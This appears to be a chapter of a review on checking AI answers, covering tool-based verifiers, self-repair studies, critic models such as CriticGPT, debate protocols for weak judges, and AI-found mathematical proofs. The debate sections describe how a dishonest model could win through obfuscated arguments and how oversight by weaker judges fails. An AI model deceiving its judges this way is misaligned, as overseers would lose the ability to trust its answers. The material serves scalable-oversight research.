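Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, repeated the loop with OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering. It solved 97.8% of ordinary Blocksworld problems unaided, so they moved on to harder ones:

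| Problems | o1-preview alone | With a sound verifier | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, plans of 20 steps or more | 24% | 98% | 7 |
| Graph colouring, 20 points | 64% | 94% | 10 |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | 13% | 44% | 7 |
| Travel itineraries | 10% | 65% | 10 |

The researchers did not test plain re-asking, but the formula above gives an idea of what it could have achieved. On hard Blocksworld, seven independent attempts could have solved at most about 85% of the problems, and ten at most 93%. The actual result was 98%, so o1-preview probably learned something from the feedback. On graph colouring and Sokoban, more attempts alone could account for the whole gain.

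A plan validator can't confirm that no plan exists, just as a Sudoku checker can't confirm that a puzzle is unsolvable. Of 100 Blocksworld problems with impossible goals, o1-preview recognized only 27 as impossible and wrote a full plan for 54.

The scores on ordinary Blocksworld are now out of date. According to *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro consistently finds plans at or near the shortest possible length, including on problems too large for the conventional planning programs in the comparison. The difference between asking a model to try again and explaining its error still matters, and it also appears in newer work on code and proofs.

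### Search engines and code interpreters

Facts can't be checked by rule as a plan can, so a verifier needs a source. Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *CRITIC*, gave ChatGPT a search tool for reviewing its answers. The model wrote a query, read up to 400 characters from the top result, criticized its answer and corrected it, for up to three rounds. The table shows how closely its answers matched the reference answers on three sets of factual questions, using a word-overlap score from 0 to 100:

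| Questions | First answer | Review without search | Review with search | Search from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ | 64.3 | 67.3 | 74.9 | 64.8 |
| TriviaQA | 79.2 | 79.9 | 81.7 | 69.8 |
| HotpotQA | 42.8 | 46.1 | 52.9 | 50.2 |

The last column matters because Kamoi and colleagues object that a model with a search engine could have used it for the first answer. On HotpotQA, where questions combine several facts, searching from the start gave most of the benefit. On the other two datasets, it did much worse than answering first and searching afterwards, possibly because a draft answer gives the model something specific to look up, as with the BrowseComp questions in the theory section.

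A code interpreter helped less. ChatGPT wrote short programs to solve math problems, then reviewed them with or without seeing the results of running them. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 78.2% with the results and to 77.0% without them. On TabMWP, a set of problems about tables, it rose from 75.0% to 89.0% with the results and to 87.0% without them. Most of the gain came from the review itself. Running a program exposes crashes and absurd results, but it doesn't show when a correct calculation answers the wrong question, as with $2.50 × 15 = $37.50 in the yogurt dialogue.

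### Unit tests

A failing test is more specific than a search result, since it gives an input on which the program goes wrong. In self-repair, the model is given the failure, explains what caused it and rewrites the program. Olausson and colleagues (2024) studied this with CodeLlama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* Explanations and repairs use computing time that could go towards generating new programs. When they compared the two approaches with equal computing time, they found several cases in which generating new programs did as well or better, especially when computing time was limited.

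They suspected that the models were bad at explaining their own bugs. Explanations from a stronger model produced much larger gains, and explanations from people helped even GPT-4.

Jha (2026), in *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?*, tested whether failing tests can at least show a newer model where to edit. The study used three open models with 26 to 32 billion parameters and a standard formula for finding suspicious lines. If $N_f$ tests fail, and a line runs in $n_f$ failing tests and $n_p$ passing ones, its suspiciousness is

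$$s=\frac{n_f}{\sqrt{N_f\,(n_f+n_p)}}.$$

Suppose two tests fail and six pass. A line that runs in both failing tests and one passing test scores $2/\sqrt{2\times 3}\approx 0.82$. A line that runs in all eight scores $2/\sqrt{2\times 8}=0.5$. The model then rewrites only the highest-scoring lines.

In only 44 of 488 failing programs did a test the model was allowed to see fail in a way that narrowed the search for the bug enough to be useful. Another 212 programs passed every visible test and failed only hidden ones. In a short program without branches, every test runs every line, so all the lines get the same score.

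The method could handle 177 programs when it had access to many of the hidden tests, which no developer would have in practice. For each program, Jha tried 16 edits of the suspicious lines and, separately, 16 fresh attempts at the whole task. Fresh attempts passed all the tests 10.1% of the time, compared with 4.4% for edits. For 40 programs, only the fresh attempts produced a working version, and for 3, only the edits did.

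Edits are much shorter than whole programs, but this didn't make up for their lower success rate. Sixteen edits together took slightly less text than one fresh program, and at least one of them worked on 6.8% of the tasks, compared with 10.1% for a single fresh program. In nearly half of the edits, the model restored exactly the lines the researchers had removed.

Studies of smaller code models found similar results. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found that fresh attempts beat self-repair and that feedback made the smallest models perform worse. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) found that showing a model its failed program also made it perform worse. Adding the results of running the program reversed that decline, but solved no more tasks overall than starting again.

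### Proof checkers

A proof can cover every input, not just the ones tested. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. A person or model usually writes high-level commands such as "simplify" or "use induction", and Lean expands these into a complete proof in a formal logic. A small program, the kernel, then checks that each step follows from the rules. Because the kernel checks the finished proof, a faulty command can waste time but can't make the kernel accept a false step.

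An accepted proof therefore shows that the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms and the definitions in use. Anyone relying on it has to trust the kernel and those axioms, and check that the author hasn't added new axioms or used Lean's placeholder for unfinished proofs.

Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, used Lean to find out which parts of a repair prompt help. They took competition-style problems that two models had failed to prove: Qwen3.6-27B, a general model, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which specializes in proofs. Each model got four more attempts at each problem, with different information in the prompt. The table gives the number of problems solved:

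| Prompt asks for a proof and includes | Qwen, of 167 | DeepSeek-Prover, of 137 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 45 | 34 |
| News that an earlier attempt failed | 33 | 35 |
| That news and the failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| That news, the failed proof and its error message | 40 | 12 |
| That news and the error message, without the proof | 41 | 30 |
| That news and a failed proof of another theorem | 42 | 33 |

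Each model's performance dropped most when it was shown its own failed proof. A failed proof of a different theorem barely lowered performance, so a longer or more discouraging prompt can't explain the drop. The cause is probably copying. When shown its own failed proof, DeepSeek-Prover repeated it exactly in 61% of attempts, and Qwen did so in 17%.

The error message helped Qwen recover from its failed proof, and the correct message helped more than one from another problem. But most of that recovery came from 50 problems where Qwen had written its proof in obsolete Lean 3 syntax, which was easy to fix once Qwen saw the message. Even with this help, Qwen did no better than when it started afresh.

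Longer histories didn't change this. On 11 problems with up to 64 attempts each, DeepSeek-Prover succeeded 75% of the time when it started over on each attempt and 25% when it could see its earlier proofs and their errors. For Qwen the figures were 63% and 45%, though with so few problems that difference may be due to chance.

None of these models had been specially trained to repair answers. *Critique-RL* (2025), which trained a model to write useful critiques, found that cycles of answer, critique and revision used computation more efficiently than generating three times as many separate answers. The advantage of starting afresh therefore applies to untrained repair and may disappear in better-trained models.

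A sound verifier can also reject correct answers for trivial reasons. Thirty of the problems in Li and Li's experiment used a notation for sums that their version of Lean's mathematical library no longer supported, so every proof of those problems failed.

### Whether the formal statement says what was meant

The more serious limitation is that somebody has to write the formal statement the kernel checks, and they can get it wrong. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0 and "3 − 5 + 5 = 5" is a theorem. Someone who meant ordinary subtraction would be proving something else. A statement can also apply to nothing. "Every shift longer than eight hours and shorter than six is legal" has a valid proof whatever the law is, because no such shift exists.

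No proof checker can detect these mistakes, because both statements are well-formed mathematics. Someone has to compare the formal version with the intended one, which takes knowledge of the subject and of Lean's definitions. For a famous theorem, many people can check the formal statement once, and everyone can then reuse it. When a model writes both the statement and the proof, it can misunderstand the intended claim and produce a verified proof of the wrong one.

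Planning experiments can show how often translation goes wrong. In *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025), models translated planning problems into a formal language. Gemini 3 Flash's translations led to correct results on 100% of a set of large Blocksworld problems, but only 31% when the problems included extra constraints. It did slightly worse, at 25%, when it wrote the plans for the constrained problems itself. The formal approach guarantees only that a plan solves the translated problem, so the verifier can't catch a constraint that the translation left out.

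### Choosing, reading and noticing

To use outside evidence well, a verifier has to choose a test that would expose the error, read the result correctly and notice what the test left out. The 212 programs that passed all their visible tests had errors that those tests missed, but people chose the tests, not the models.

Verifiers also misread results. Stechly and colleagues tested GPT-4 on expressions that equal 24. It calculated 24 for 81.6% of them but marked only 79.1% as correct, so it sometimes rejected an answer after confirming it. Reading an image is harder. *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (2026) studied verifiers that look at the pictures drawing code produces. Most of their wrong feedback described things that weren't in the picture or the instruction, or misunderstood the instruction.

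*When Verification Fails* (Liu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) is about noticing what remains unchecked. Suppose a trial report states that 12 of 100 patients on a drug had headaches and 15 of 100 on a placebo did. Someone claims, "Twelve patients on the drug had headaches, more than on the placebo." The first half matches the report. The second half is false, but a verifier has to compare two numbers to see that. A verifier that checks only the most prominent part will accept the claim.

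Most existing tests of claim-checking can't detect this shortcut, because their false claims have a mistake in the most prominent part. Liu and colleagues therefore built about 200 new false claims for each of three kinds of evidence, in which the obvious facts were right but a conclusion drawn from them was wrong. GPT-5-mini generated these claims, and people removed any that were ambiguous or accidentally true. These are results for two of the three kinds:

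| Model and evidence | True claims accepted | Ordinary false claims rejected | New false claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trial reports | 80.2% | 94.1% | 88.7% |
| GPT-5.4, charts | 55.9% | 92.5% | 87.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, trial reports | 75.7% | 91.6% | 86.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, charts | 52.6% | 94.8% | 83.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, trial reports | 86.1% | 86.6% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, charts | 75.6% | 87.3% | 60.6% |

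All eight commercial models in the study caught fewer of the new false claims than of the ordinary ones. The models that caught the most false claims also tended to reject many true ones. On charts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected almost half of the true claims.

Part of the drop may come from a general tendency to accept claims that combine several facts, rather than from the shortcut. The models were also more likely to accept true claims of this kind than ordinary true claims.

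When Liu and colleagues gave the models a list of the relevant facts, the models did not consistently reject more of the new false claims. They rejected more when the researchers also explained how the facts fit together. When the researchers stated the overall conclusion, so that the models only had to compare two sentences, rejection was nearly perfect on text and tables. So the models mostly had the facts they needed but failed to combine them.

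Gemini 3 Flash caught more false claims when told to accept a claim only if the evidence supported every part, and more still when it first had to list the parts. But these stricter instructions also made it reject more true claims. Training a small Qwen model on such examples had a similar effect: it rejected more claims in general without reasoning any better about them.

The table below compares the main sources of evidence, including reference answers from the previous section.

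| Evidence | What it guarantees | Knowledge it still demands | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Nothing, though it may supply a missing fact | What to search for and which pages to trust | The page is wrong or concerns something else |
| A source document | What the source states | How its facts combine | The verifier confirms the obvious part of a claim and misses a false one |
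| Calculator or code interpreter | The result of the calculation as written | Whether the calculation fits the question | Correct arithmetic on the wrong quantities |
| Unit tests | The expected results on the tested inputs | Which inputs could expose a bug | The bug affects only untested inputs |
| Plan validator or constraint checker | The answer obeys the formal rules and reaches the formal goal | Whether the rules include everything that matters | A missing or mistranslated constraint |
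| Proof checker | The formal statement follows from the axioms and definitions | Whether the statement says what its author meant | A valid proof of a different or empty claim |
| Reference answer | Nothing, unless the reference is correct | Whether two answers mean the same thing | A wrong key, or a right answer missing from it |

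## Experiments with critics and debate for judges who know less

Often no tool can check whether an answer is right, and the person or model judging it knows less than the solver. A critic, a model that lists problems in an answer, can help such a judge by pointing out a flaw the judge can confirm.

The benefit depends on the judge as well as the critic. In the theory section, a verifier accepted 540 of 600 right answers and 160 of 400 wrong ones, so 77% of the accepted answers were right. Suppose a critic finds the real flaw in half of the accepted wrong answers, and the judge confirms 80% of those flaws. The judge then rejects 64 of the 160, leaving 96. Suppose the critic also wrongly reports flaws in 30% of the accepted right answers. If the judge believes only 20% of these false alarms, 508 right answers remain, and 84% of the accepted answers are right. If the judge believes false alarms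 as often as real flaws, 81% are right.

More generally, let the critic find the real flaw in a share $c$ of wrong answers and allege a flaw in a share $a$ of right ones, and let the judge believe a share $k$ of the real flaws and $b$ of the false ones. If the judge otherwise decides as before, the critic raises the accuracy of accepted answers only if

$$ck > ab.$$

### Critiques of summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained OpenAI models of the GPT-3 era to summarize one aspect of a text and to criticize such summaries. In one example, the summary describes a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the setting is a video game, which a reader can confirm from the text.

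People then looked for flaws in summaries, with or without eight of the model's critiques. Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had hidden on purpose. Readers found these flaws 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without. The writers judged about the same share of the readers' criticisms valid in both cases (71% and 73%).

Saunders and colleagues also compared three abilities of the same model. Generating is producing an answer, discriminating is telling whether an answer has flaws, and critiquing is stating a flaw in words. To put them on one scale, they measured the quality of the answer that each ability leads to:

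- For generating, they took a single answer.
- For discriminating, the model wrote two answers and kept the one it rated less likely to have flaws.
- For critiquing, the model wrote two answers and a critique of each. A person, or a program on the artificial tasks, judged the critiques, and the answer with the less serious valid criticism won.

On summaries and 3SAT problems, discriminating led to better answers than critiquing. The models could evidently tell that some answers were worse without giving a valid reason. On summaries, this gap did not shrink in larger models. Critiquing led to better answers on addition and reading comprehension.

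A model may detect a flaw without explaining it because it can't put what it knows into words, or because its training never taught it to explain that kind of flaw. These models learned by imitating human critiques, so they were unlikely to raise problems that no human critic would have. The model may also rely on a clue that isn't a flaw. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it could recognize a writer's style and guess that this writer's summaries are often poor. That would make its ratings more accurate without giving a judge any flaw to check.

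### CriticGPT and what followed

Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) introduced CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticize code. Paid programmers inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had caught it in review. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they already knew what the bug was, they could easily tell whether a critique had found it.

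One task was to write a function that opens files only if they are in the folder "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir". CriticGPT pointed out that files in a similarly named folder would pass this check. A programmer might well miss the problem, but can confirm it in seconds, because "/safedir2/secrets" also begins with "/safedir".

CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more inserted bugs than human reviewers did, and raters preferred the models' critiques of these bugs to the human ones more than 80% of the time. The reviewers typically had five years of experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. On natural bugs, which were ChatGPT's own mistakes, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But a person had already caught every one of these bugs, so this result doesn't measure how well a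 critic finds bugs that people miss. The inserted bugs were harder to find but weren't typical of the mistakes models make.

CriticGPT also invented more bugs and raised more trivial complaints than people did, though fewer than ChatGPT. When reviewers started from its critique and deleted or added comments, they found about as many real problems as CriticGPT alone, with fewer false alarms. Raters preferred these joint critiques to those of unaided reviewers 60% of the time. However, OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that invented problems sometimes led people to mislabel answers.

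McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which contained no code. When it reported a problem, a second rater who saw the critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second raters marked down 6% of "flawless" answers to a similar degree. Part of the difference may come from the critiques persuading people, since nobody had an independent record of which answers were flawed.

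In another experiment, the researchers did have such a record, and the critic did not significantly help. Reviewers had 20 minutes to pick which of two solutions to a hard programming problem passed all the tests, without running any code. The researchers had generated many solutions to find such pairs but only one critique for each solution, and they suspect the critic could not spot bugs this subtle with so little computation.

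These results come from models that are now old. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's successor to CriticGPT, a code reviewer that relies partly on outside evidence, since it can read a project's whole code base and run programs. With these abilities, GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the changed lines.

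Trębacz and colleagues want the reviewer to report a problem only if the expected benefit is worth the reader's time:

$$\Pr(\text{correct})\times\text{cost saved}-\text{cost of checking}-\Pr(\text{incorrect})\times\text{cost of a false alarm}.$$

Suppose catching a real bug saves 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 10, and a false alarm does harm equal to losing another 20. A comment that is 70% likely to be correct is worth 42 − 10 − 6 = 26 minutes. One that is 20% likely to be correct is worth 12 − 10 − 16 = −14 minutes, so the reviewer should leave it out. For checks used in training, where no person has to read the reports, OpenAI accepts more false alarms to catch more mistakes.

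### How a debate narrows a claim

A critique can itself be wrong, and a judge who can't tell may need somebody to criticize the critique. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, turn this into a game:

1. Two models see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which model gave the most useful true information.
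4. That model wins and the other loses.

The models train by playing this game, in the hope that honesty becomes the best strategy. This depends on the paper's central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

Irving and colleagues compare debate with complexity classes. If the judge can run any polynomial-time check $H$ but gets no help, the judge can answer the questions in P. With one argument $x_0$ to check, the judge can confirm the "yes" answers in NP. In a debate, the other side may reply with $x_1$, the first side may answer with $x_2$, and so on. The first debater has a winning strategy if

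$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\cdots\; H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\ldots)=1,$$

meaning that there is an opening argument $x_0$ such that, for every reply $x_1$, there is an answer $x_2$, and so on, after which the judge says yes to question $q$. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play answers every question in PSPACE. This class contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, and most researchers believe it is larger.

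Counting primes shows how a debate can get by with a weak judge. There are 18 primes from 1 to 64, but suppose Alice claims there are 19. She has to split every range that Bob disputes into two halves and give a count for each:

| Disputed range | Alice's counts for the two halves | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|
| 1–64: 19 primes | 1–32: 11, 33–64: 8 | 33–64 |
| 33–64: 8 primes | 33–48: 4, 49–64: 4 | 49–64 |
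| 49–64: 4 primes | 49–56: 2, 57–64: 2 | 49–56 |
| 49–56: 2 primes | 49–52: 1, 53–56: 1 | 49–52 |
| 49–52: 1 prime | 49–50: 1, 51–52: 0 | 49–50 |
| 49–50: 1 prime | 49: prime, 50: not prime | 49 |

The judge only has to check that each pair of counts adds up, and that 49 is 7 × 7. For the primes up to a billion, the debate would take about 30 rounds instead of six. If Alice had told the truth at the start, Bob would have had no false count to pursue.

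But Bob has to know which half contains the false count, so he must be able to count the primes himself. The theorem assumes debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and Irving and colleagues present it only as an analogy.

### When the debaters have a text the judge can't see

Most early experiments made the judge weaker by hiding information. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories, each with one right and one wrong answer. The debaters could read the story, but the judge could not. A program marked which of the debaters' quotations appeared in the story. For comparison, some judges instead questioned a single adviser, who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half, a setup called consultancy.

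| Judge | Alone | With one adviser | With two debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The model with one adviser did little better than the 50% a judge would score by always agreeing with the adviser. A model judge with access to the story scored 92.5%, and people with access to the stories had scored 89% in earlier work.

When the researchers selected more persuasive statements, model judges became more accurate with two debaters and less accurate with a lone adviser. A lone adviser who is wrong can leave out the passage that would reveal the mistake, but a second debater can quote it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites earlier experiments in which this kind of omission caused many of the human judges' errors.

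The verified quotations were essential to this result. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater could make up a story in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge could not detect it. Even with verified quotations, when human judges picked the wrong answer, the honest debater had most often argued weakly for the right one, usually because of poorly chosen quotations.

These experiments show that debate can reveal hidden evidence. We learn less from them about judges who have all the evidence but can't follow the reasoning.

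### When the judge only reasons less well

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested both situations on nine tasks. Gemini 1.5 Pro provided the debaters and the advisers. Debate beat a lone adviser with an assigned answer across all the tasks. But compared with letting the judge answer alone, the results depended on whether the debaters had a hidden text:

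| Judge | Debate compared with judging alone, hidden text | Debate compared with judging alone, no hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

The last column covers text-only questions in subjects such as mathematics, logic and science. GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro are the most informative judges here, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the debates and Gemini 1.5 Pro was as strong as the debaters. Their results suggest that debate helped slightly or not at all. On questions with a hidden text, every judge did best when it could read the text itself.

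Debate can easily beat a lone adviser who is wrong half the time, so Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the adviser, or one of the debaters, argued for the answer the model would have chosen itself. On the text-only questions without a hidden text, that answer was right 84% of the time, so a judge who always agreed would score 84%. Judges tended to agree with a lone adviser, whether right or wrong. When an opponent was present, they rejected far more of the wrong choices but also somewhat more of the right ones, so their overall accuracy was no higher than with the adviser, and for weaker judges it was lower. Debate may still be the better source of training rewards, because judges would reward fewer mistakes.

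Assigning positions also forces one debater to argue against the truth. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let a critic agree or disagree with the solver's answer. The judge saw the whole problem and the answer, and had to say whether the answer was right. The researchers used programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles, so that they could grade the verdicts by program. In each pair, the same model acted as solver and critic:

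| Task | Solver and critic | Judge | Solved by solver / by judge | Gain from adding the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 |

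The gains are in points of macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies right answers and wrong ones. The baseline is a judge who hears only the solver defending its answer. The two small differences could be due to chance. The first gain also depends on the prompt, since a simpler prompt gave a gain of 7.3 points.

In the three pairs that benefited, the judge's false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the judge rejected about as many right answers as before. The critic had given the judge something specific to check, such as an input on which the program fails. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. These judges also checked the answer themselves much less often when they had a critique, and took the critic's opinion as evidence. Five pairs are too few to show which problem matters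 more.

Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds made no measurable difference. Kenton and colleagues also found that one round worked about as well as three. The prime-counting debate needs all its rounds to narrow the dispute, so these experiments provide little evidence that current models use later rounds in that way.

Human judges have produced mixed results too. Kenton and colleagues cite two experiments from 2022 in which people debated other people about hidden texts without significantly improving the judges' accuracy. But in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges became more accurate in debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries. In one setting with model judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from about 85% to 79%.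 By the usual test, the gain is barely statistically significant and the loss narrowly misses significance, so the contrast between these two models is weak evidence. The title also oversimplifies the model results, since one of the models improved.

### Flaws that neither side can locate

In the prime-counting debate, Bob won because he could tell which half was wrong. A dishonest debater can try to prevent this with an obfuscated argument, one whose flaw nobody can find. The problem came up in debate experiments that the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes reported in 2020.

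Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Bob can quickly show that it isn't prime without finding its factors. As a small example, $2^{90}$ leaves a remainder of 64 when divided by 91. If 91 were prime, the remainder would be 1, so 91 isn't prime, although the test doesn't reveal that its factors are 7 and 13.

Alice now divides the range of possible factors into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these ten claims is false, but he can't tell which without factoring the number, which is impractical at this size. If he guesses an interval, Alice divides it again. The debate will almost certainly end with a number that isn't a factor, and Alice will win.

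In this example, the judge could run Bob's test and ignore the argument about intervals. Most long arguments have no such test, and Bob may have good reasons to suspect a mistake but no proof of one. The judge can't just accept "there is a flaw somewhere", because a dishonest Bob could say that about any correct argument.

An earlier reply, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), limited the work an honest debater has to do. In its debates, an honest side can win with a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent that takes exponentially many. However, the debaters have to write out the complete argument in a form people can check, which for a large piece of software might mean documenting why every part works.

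*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the short debate but gives the two sides different jobs. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. She divides that subclaim again, and the debate continues until the last question is small enough for a person to judge. Alice earns points in proportion to Bob's error, but only if she names its direction correctly.

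This lets Bob express what he knows about the ten intervals. If one claim is false and nobody can tell which, he gives each a 90% chance of being true but still says they can't all be true. Alice will probably pick a true one, in which case Bob's estimate is only 10 points too low. She can't find a large error because she doesn't know where the flaw is either.

The researchers prove that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice can't exploit by much, using computation comparable to hers up to a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims. That factor is 64 for two subclaims but about a billion for ten, so each step must have few subclaims.

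For an honest Alice to win, the theorem needs two conditions. She must be able to answer every subclaim in her own argument correctly, and the argument must be stable. Stability with parameter $\rho$ means that if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, then

$$\Pr(\text{the conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon.$$

A small $\rho$ means the conclusion doesn't depend on any single piece of evidence. If 60 of 90 studies find that a drug works, 15 of the 60 would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate $\rho = 4$ for this case. By contrast, if an argument has ten steps that must all be right, one randomly placed mistake makes each step wrong 10% of the time but always invalidates the conclusion, so $\rho = 10$.

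The proof guarantees an honest Alice an average reward of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, where $d$ is the number of times the debate divides a claim. With $d = 3$, that is 1/256 for the drug studies and 1/10,000 for the ten-step argument. Differences that small may be hard to learn from in training. A correct argument loses if it is too unstable, because the method can't distinguish it from an obfuscated one. The method therefore errs towards rejecting good answers, which is safer than rewarding answers with hidden flaws.

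The July 2026 revision of the theorem corrects an error in the original definition of stability that affected the main result. Like the earlier theory, the theorem assumes that the person's final judgment is right and that training finds the best strategies.

### When both debaters share a mistake

Irving and colleagues suggest using two copies of one model, so that neither debater is stronger than the other. But if both copies believe that Rio de Janeiro is the capital of Brazil, neither has a reason to mention Brasília, and the judge may take their agreement as confirmation. The medical models judged their own wrong answers leniently, which suggests that this danger is realistic.

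A second copy of a model can still expose some of the first copy's errors. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, both debaters were Gemini 1.5 Pro. When one copy chose the wrong answer, the other had to argue for the alternative, and judges noticed the mistake much more often than they did with a single adviser. But each question had only two possible answers, so the experiment in effect gave the second copy the right answer, which someone would have to think of first outside an experiment.

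In the study by Elasky and colleagues, the critic had no such help. It was a copy of the solver and decided for itself whether to object, yet in three of the five pairs it still helped the judge reject wrong answers. The model must therefore have been able to recognize some of its own errors when it read the answer as a critic. The results don't show how many errors both copies missed.

OpenAI's code reviewer also uses the same underlying model that writes the code. When Trębacz and colleagues gave the reviewer less computation, its ability to find known bugs dropped faster on the model's code than on people's code. This could be because the reviewer has the same blind spots as the model that wrote the code, or because the bugs in the model's code are subtler. The test used only bugs that people had already confirmed, so it couldn't include mistakes that everyone missed.

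### What the judge still has to know

Debate reduces the knowledge a judge needs, but the judge still has to settle the last disputed step. For the primes, that takes addition and one multiplication. Irving and colleagues also imagine a debate about a mathematical proof thousands of pages long in a field the judge has never studied. The debaters might narrow the dispute to whether one statement follows from three others, and the judge could check the logic without understanding all the terms. The researchers leave open whether people can do this reliably, or whether a debater could insert a step that only looks logical.

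The judge also has to accept premises that both debaters take for granted, even if they sound wrong. People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and a short debate may never reach the point the judge is wrong about. *Confirmation bias* (2025) treats this tendency as a challenge for methods that let weaker judges oversee stronger systems.

Disputes about facts are harder to narrow down than disputes about logic. In the telephone lease example from the experiments on reference answers, one debater might report an expense of $3,000 and the other $7,875. They would soon agree that the dispute is about whether the company may spread the payments evenly. A judge could settle that in a minute by looking up the accounting standard, but without access to it would have only two confident claims to choose between.

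## What systems in use show

The experiments so far used questions with known answers, mostly on models that newer ones have since surpassed. Systems in use give evidence about newer models and harder work, including problems that nobody had solved. But when nobody knows the answer beforehand, an error that every check misses looks like a success. This evidence also rarely includes a comparison group, and people tend to report the cases that interest them, often involving tools they built themselves.

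Mathematics is a good place to look, because mathematicians usually end up agreeing on whether a proof is right. In 2026 AI models also produced proofs faster than people could read them. The Stanford mathematician Shurui Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, lists the main results, including these:

| Result | What came out first | Who or what checked it |
|---|---|---|
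| Unit distance conjecture, disproved in May | A construction from number theory | Nine mathematicians |
| Jacobian conjecture, disproved in July | One explicit formula | Proof checkers, within a day |
| Complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere, August | A 108-page manuscript | Specialists, and a Lean formalization |
| Navier–Stokes equations with an outside force, September | A proof with about 230,000 lines of Lean | Lean, with a dispute about the formal statement |
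| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, October | Papers, some with Lean proofs | Lean for some, people and models for others |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | About 17 million lines of Lean | Several independent proof checkers |

### Seventeen million lines in a day

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, says where a certain function equals zero, which describes how the prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude over about six weeks. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the Lean code fills 175,187 files. A short note accompanied the proof instead of a conventional paper.

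The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its shared library of mathematics, Mathlib, certified the proof. Their joint statement, which the Chinese news site IT之家 reprinted in *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026), describes four checks:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is the one in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
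3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that relies only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched Alpöge's theorem exactly.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's own kernel accepted it, as did several other checkers, some of which outsiders had written in different programming languages.

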